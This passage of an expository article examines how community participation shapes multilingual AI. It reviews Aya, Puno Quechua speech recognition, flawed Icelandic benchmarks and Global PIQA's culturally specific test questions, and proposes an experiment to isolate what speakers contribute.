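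The 0.7% figure leaves out other human work. Aya's contributors wrote templates in 74 languages, and at least two reviewers checked every template in the older collection. The reviewers removed half of the English templates and over a third of the multilingual ones. The new templates and the removals account for most of Aya's improvement on the reasoning tests. If a language has only a few volunteers, they may therefore help a model more by writing templates and checking data than by writing individual examples.

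### Aya's successors

Later Aya models have relied on other techniques. In *Multilingual Arbitrage*, Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024) generated training data with several teacher models instead of one, because different models do best in different languages. This raised the trained model's win rate in answer comparisons by up to 56.5% over the best single teacher. The least-resourced languages in the study gained the most.

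*Aya Expanse* (2024) combined this approach with preference training and model merging, which blends the internal numbers of separately trained models. It tested the resulting models on prompts translated into 23 languages. Aya Expanse covers only those languages, according to Cohere's *Aya Family of Models*, compared with 101 for the first Aya model.

Tiny Aya (2026) is a 3.35-billion-parameter model that covers 70 languages and can run on a user's own device. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that the model strongly favours the best-resourced languages and underperforms in those with low or moderate resources. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) builds on Tiny Aya to create a model that reasons in the user's language.

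The developers changed the underlying model, the languages and the training method between versions, so we can't tell from the successors what the volunteers' pairs contributed. The successors show that a company can keep improving a multilingual model after a participatory project ends, but it is less certain whether the languages with the fewest resources share in the improvement.

### A few thousand translations

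Data from speakers may matter more when a model has little else to learn from. In 2022, Adelani and colleagues adapted existing models to translate news in 16 African languages. The most effective strategy was to fine-tune a large model on only a few thousand high-quality translated sentences. This worked both for languages the model had not learned before and for a new kind of text.

The finding is encouraging for small communities. Vavanagi, for example, already has enough Hula–English pairs to try the method. The finding also partly supports the engineering case, because a few thousand sentences help this much only if someone has already trained a large model on other languages. But the study measured the value of good translations, which might have been just as useful if a company had commissioned them without giving the translators any say.

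### Speech recognition in Puno Quechua

About 465,000 people speak Puno Quechua in southern Peru. Schools there teach almost entirely in Spanish, so most speakers can't read or write their own language, and a chatbot that requires typing is of little use to them. Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues (2026), in *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua*, describe a project to build speech recognition for the language in four phases:

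1. **Planning.** The team formed partnerships with a local university and a community group, Illariy Ch'aska, and assessed what people needed.
2. **Preparation.** It translated Mozilla's Common Voice website into Puno Quechua, chose a licence, and prepared sentences and questions about farming, healthcare and technology.
3. **Collection.** Volunteers read aloud, answered questions, or checked and transcribed recordings, depending on their skills.
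4. **Deployment.** The team published the data, gave participants certificates and vouchers, and assessed the project's impact.

Of the 396 people who registered for the campaign in January and February 2026, 151 contributed and 31 completed it. Their contributions and earlier recordings produced 36 hours of speech with human-checked transcripts. Only 5.5 of those hours were spontaneous speech, which is harder to transcribe when few people can write the language. The team used one of Meta's Omnilingual models to transcribe another 30 hours.

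They then took XLS-R, an older model trained on speech in 128 languages, and trained it to learn the sounds of Puno Quechua from 65 hours of untranscribed recordings. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the transcribed speech. The table gives the percentage of words each model got wrong.

| Model | Scripted speech | Spontaneous speech | Radio and social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's largest Omnilingual model, without further training | 26.6 | 11.1 | 23.7 |
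| XLS-R, trained on checked transcripts | 1.2 | 13.6 | 35.0 |
| XLS-R, trained on checked and automatic transcripts | 2.1 | 3.2 | 27.4 |

The models were tested on different recordings, which makes the large apparent improvement on the project's own kinds of recordings less certain. Meta's model was tested on samples of 1,000 files, while XLS-R's test on spontaneous speech used about 16 minutes of audio. Huaman and colleagues also don't say whether they kept speakers and sentences from the training recordings out of the test recordings. If there was overlap, an error rate of 1% or 2% would overstate how well the model handles a new speaker.

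On radio and social media recordings, Meta's model did better than any of the team's models. Huaman and colleagues point out that their own model needs about 2 gigabytes of memory instead of 30, so it can run on ordinary hardware. But size is probably not the main reason for the difference in accuracy, because a much smaller Omnilingual model got only 24.4% of words wrong on the same recordings. More varied training speech would probably help the local model more than making it larger.

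The automatic transcripts reduced errors in spontaneous speech by about three-quarters. This result combined the engineering and participatory approaches, since volunteers supplied the speech and Meta's model supplied transcripts that few people could write. Any model needs recordings of a language to learn to recognise it, so the useful comparison is between different ways of organising the collection. Te Hiku Media's error rate also fell as its collection grew, but neither it nor the Quechua project had a comparison group of speakers recorded without community partners.

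### What goes wrong in tests that nobody checks

Even a well-designed comparison is of little use if the test is bad. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 tests that developers use for Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, read a sample from each test and marked every item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The table shows the average share of items they considered valid in the machine-made tests.

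| Test | How it was made | Valid items |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 0% |
| MMLU | Machine translation | under 10% |
| ARC, version used by EuroEval | Machine translation | 20% |
| MultiWikiQA | A language model wrote questions from Wikipedia | under 50% |
| ARC, version used by Miðeind | Machine translation, with most names changed to Icelandic ones | 55% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two Icelandic versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions. The version used by Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, had severe flaws in 7% of its questions, compared with 37% in the version on the European leaderboard EuroEval. Miðeind's version was still unreliable. In a question about pasteurisation, the software had replaced Pasteur's surname with an Icelandic one, making him "Louis Guðmundsson". One question in the EuroEval version consists only of the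 Icelandic word for "gases", repeated 399 times.

The sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland, had no severely flawed items. Checking also helped when a model had written the questions, as a set that speakers had corrected was much better than MultiWikiQA, though it still had mistakes. But a claim that people made a test isn't enough. Belebele was reportedly translated by human experts without machine translation, yet one Icelandic answer uses the word for the bird instead of the name of the country Turkey.

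Some of the problems came from how the tests were designed. In ScaLA, a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. Its developers made the ungrammatical ones by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words, and they checked a sample of these only in Danish. Some Icelandic sentences are still correct after a word is deleted. Much of the text also came from parliamentary transcripts, where "Speaker rings" can appear in the middle of a sentence to record that someone's time is up. GAMBIT+, a test of gender bias in translation, needs a masculine and a feminine word for each occupation. Icelandic seldom has both, so the model that generated the test invented feminine words.

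The raters knew which tests were machine-made, and this may have made them stricter. They also often disagreed about the worst ones, and they read only 28 items from MMLU. On HellaSwag, at least, their disagreement doesn't affect the main result, because they disagreed only about whether each item was flawed or severely flawed.

Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure whether the flaws change how models rank, but they could if most questions are flawed. Suppose one model answers 90% of valid four-option questions correctly and another answers 80%, and both have to guess on flawed ones. If 20% of the questions are flawed, the models score 77% and 69%, and the better one is still clearly ahead. If 90% are flawed, they score 31.5% and 30.5%, a difference that a few hundred questions can't reliably detect. Real flaws could be less harmful than this, because a model can often answer a question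 correctly despite a clumsy translation. They could also be more harmful if one model was trained on more translated Icelandic than another.

### Translated and localised tests

Even a perfectly translated test can include questions that are irrelevant to its new audience. ARC, for example, has a question about why Nevada gets so little rain, which is poorly suited to measuring what a model can do for people in Iceland. Localised tests replace such questions or start from local material, such as a country's own school exams. *Global PIQA* (2025) cites a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues, which found that scores on localised tests correlated more strongly with people's judgements of models than scores on translated tests did.

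This is probably the most direct evidence that localising a test makes it more valid. But a local exam differs from a translated one in more than its cultural content. The local exam may also be better written, or cover subjects that matter more to the people judging the models. Localised tests also usually concentrate on difficult factual questions and leave out everyday knowledge that most people in a community share but seldom write down.

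### How speakers wrote Global PIQA

Global PIQA is meant to fill that gap. More than 350 contributors from over 65 countries built it for 141 language varieties. Most were researchers who speak the languages they worked on, from undergraduates to professors. They weren't paid, but the organisers offered co-authorship to everyone whose data they included.

The test has two parts. The first covers 136 varieties, with 100 questions written separately for each. Every question has one right answer and one wrong one, which an average native speaker should be able to tell apart. The organisers asked contributors to write questions on subjects such as local food, customs and household objects, and to make the wrong answer plausible. Within these guidelines, each of the 146 groups chose its own subjects and methods.

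Most groups (128) drafted every question without a language model. One group spent a month adapting sentences its members heard from family and friends. Another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. Sixteen groups started from model-written questions and had to discard many of them. The two groups that reported how many they kept had kept 14.6% and 22.0%. A Tamil group tried models and found the questions "consistently inadequate".

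Those two figures suggest that models were poor at this task, but they come from only two of the 16 groups. The paper gives no matching figure for how many human drafts the groups rejected. It also doesn't compare the time needed to write a good question with the time needed to filter out five or six bad ones.

The organisers then machine-translated the questions into English and removed those that looked too easy or didn't fit the task. They marked a question as culturally specific if it used words that don't translate well, described a holiday, tradition or saying, or had an answer that probably varies by region. From 29,100 questions they selected 100 per variety, taking culturally specific ones first. In the final set, 59.9% of questions are culturally specific, partly because of this selection, since the full collection contained many general questions. The organisers decided which of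 the contributors' questions counted as culturally specific, often from an English translation.

At least one native speaker checked every question in the final set, and 97.8% of questions had more than one such check. Contributors still changed 7.3% of the questions in the original language at the last stage, which suggests that projects relying on a single check may miss problems.

The second part of the test has 103 questions that are meant to suit any culture. Two native English speakers wrote the originals, software translated them into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the results. Even when a subject is familiar everywhere, a question about it can become unanswerable in a language that lacks the necessary words. The organisers dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria,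 has no words for north, south, east and west, so its version omits two questions that depended on them.

### Global PIQA's results

The paper's 2026 revision reports results for models up to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some averaged over 90% on both parts of the test. Gemma 4 31B, the study's best model with downloadable weights, averaged 84.9% on the local questions and 82.4% on the translated ones. On the translated questions, it scored 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa.

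High averages can hide very poor results. The best proprietary model still had a gap of 68 percentage points between its best and worst languages on the translated questions. The next table shows the highest score that any model achieved in six African languages. The two parts of the test aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores 25% on the translated questions, which have four options, and 50% on the local ones. The last two columns adjust for this:

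adjusted score = (score − guessing score) ÷ (100% − guessing score)

| Language | Translated | Local | Translated, adjusted | Local, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% | 11% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 55% | 78% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |

In Lingala and Malagasy, models did well on the translated questions but much worse on local ones, with a difference of over 40 points in both languages after the adjustment. The paper suggests that models have learned these languages better than the cultures. A developer who relied on a translated test would miss this weakness.

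Models did far better on the questions Isoko speakers wrote than on the translated ones, but the speakers may simply have written easier questions. Difficulty varies from group to group, so a local score can't show that a model knows more about one culture than another. Each language also has only 100 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The score on local questions was 70% for Sundanese, which has tens of millions of speakers. The best score for Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan, was 59%, close to guessing.

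Newer models may have closed some of these gaps. The test's licence forbids training on the questions, which should help keep later scores meaningful if developers comply. The questions can help developers decide which languages need more work, but the paper does not test whether a model improves after its developers act on the results, as Te Hiku Media's recogniser did.

### Too few people to do the checking

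Global PIQA needed over 350 people to cover 141 language varieties with 100 questions each. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that the ability to build models has outgrown the supply of people who can judge them. Checking a label used to require little more than literacy in a language, but judging whether a chatbot's long answer is accurate, safe and culturally appropriate takes much deeper knowledge.

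Marivate counts 2,144 languages in Africa. Speech recognition exists for at least 150 of them, a major benchmark covers 64, and a regional language model supports 20. In Southeast Asia, a large benchmark project covers 36 of roughly 1,300 indigenous languages. These figures come from separate studies with different methods, so they are better evidence of the size of the gap than of the stage at which languages are left out. Marivate also acknowledges that the survey draws on selected papers and mostly on African experience.

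The survey attributes the problem partly to a shortage of qualified people and partly to companies and universities, which often ask communities for demanding work without offering fair pay, credit or any control over the resulting models. Fair pay would probably attract more evaluators, at least in languages with many speakers. It would help less with a language that has only a few hundred.

One response is to use people's time more selectively. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates which questions are best at telling models apart. In a common version:

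chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A question with high discrimination separates a slightly better model from a slightly worse one. Speakers don't need to check answers to a question that every model gets right, because those answers can't show which model is better. But someone first has to collect enough answers to estimate how well each question separates models, and that is hardest in the languages with the fewest evaluators. The questions that best separate existing models may also not be the ones that matter most to speakers.

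Using a language model as the judge requires even fewer people, but the judge may be as weak in the language as the model it evaluates. According to Marivate, global volunteer projects such as Aya can rely too heavily on emigrants and people with good internet access. Marivate recommends building a single, carefully checked dataset that a community owns and needs, instead of collecting huge amounts of unchecked text. This would improve quality in that language but delay work on others.

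### Separating participation from everything else

To isolate the effect of participation, researchers would have to train the same model, in the same way, on data from projects that differ only in what speakers do. Speakers can contribute text, decisions or both, which gives four versions:

| Version | Who produces the examples | Who chooses the subjects and sets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | A model or translation system | Developers |
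| B | Speakers | Developers |
| C | A model or translation system | Speakers |
| D | Speakers | Speakers |

Comparing A with B would show how much speakers' text helps, and comparing B with D would show how much it helps to let speakers decide. Version C would show whether speakers can improve machine-made data by directing how it is made. This approach could be worthwhile in languages that models already write fairly well.

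Researchers would need to run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of examples and once with equal budgets. Speakers' text might produce the better model when the numbers are equal, because each example is better. But developers usually have to choose how to spend a fixed budget, and the same money would buy far more text for version A. Each version would need several training runs, in several languages, to show how much the results vary by chance. A separate group of speakers should write the test and rate the answers without knowing which model produced them. If the contributors wrote the test, the model trained on their text might score well simply because the questions resembled its training data.

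None of the studies described here has done this. Aya added speakers' text to a model but didn't test an equal amount of other text in its place. The European comparison of native and translated text used equal amounts of each, but the native text came from the web, and its writers had no part in the project. Collective Constitutional AI changed only who chose the principles, but all its participants lived in the United States. The Quechua project and Global PIQA involved speakers throughout but included no comparison without them.

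Even a good experiment would miss part of what control can change. If the speakers in version D chose a dictionary instead of a chatbot, or no model at all, there would be nothing to compare with version B.
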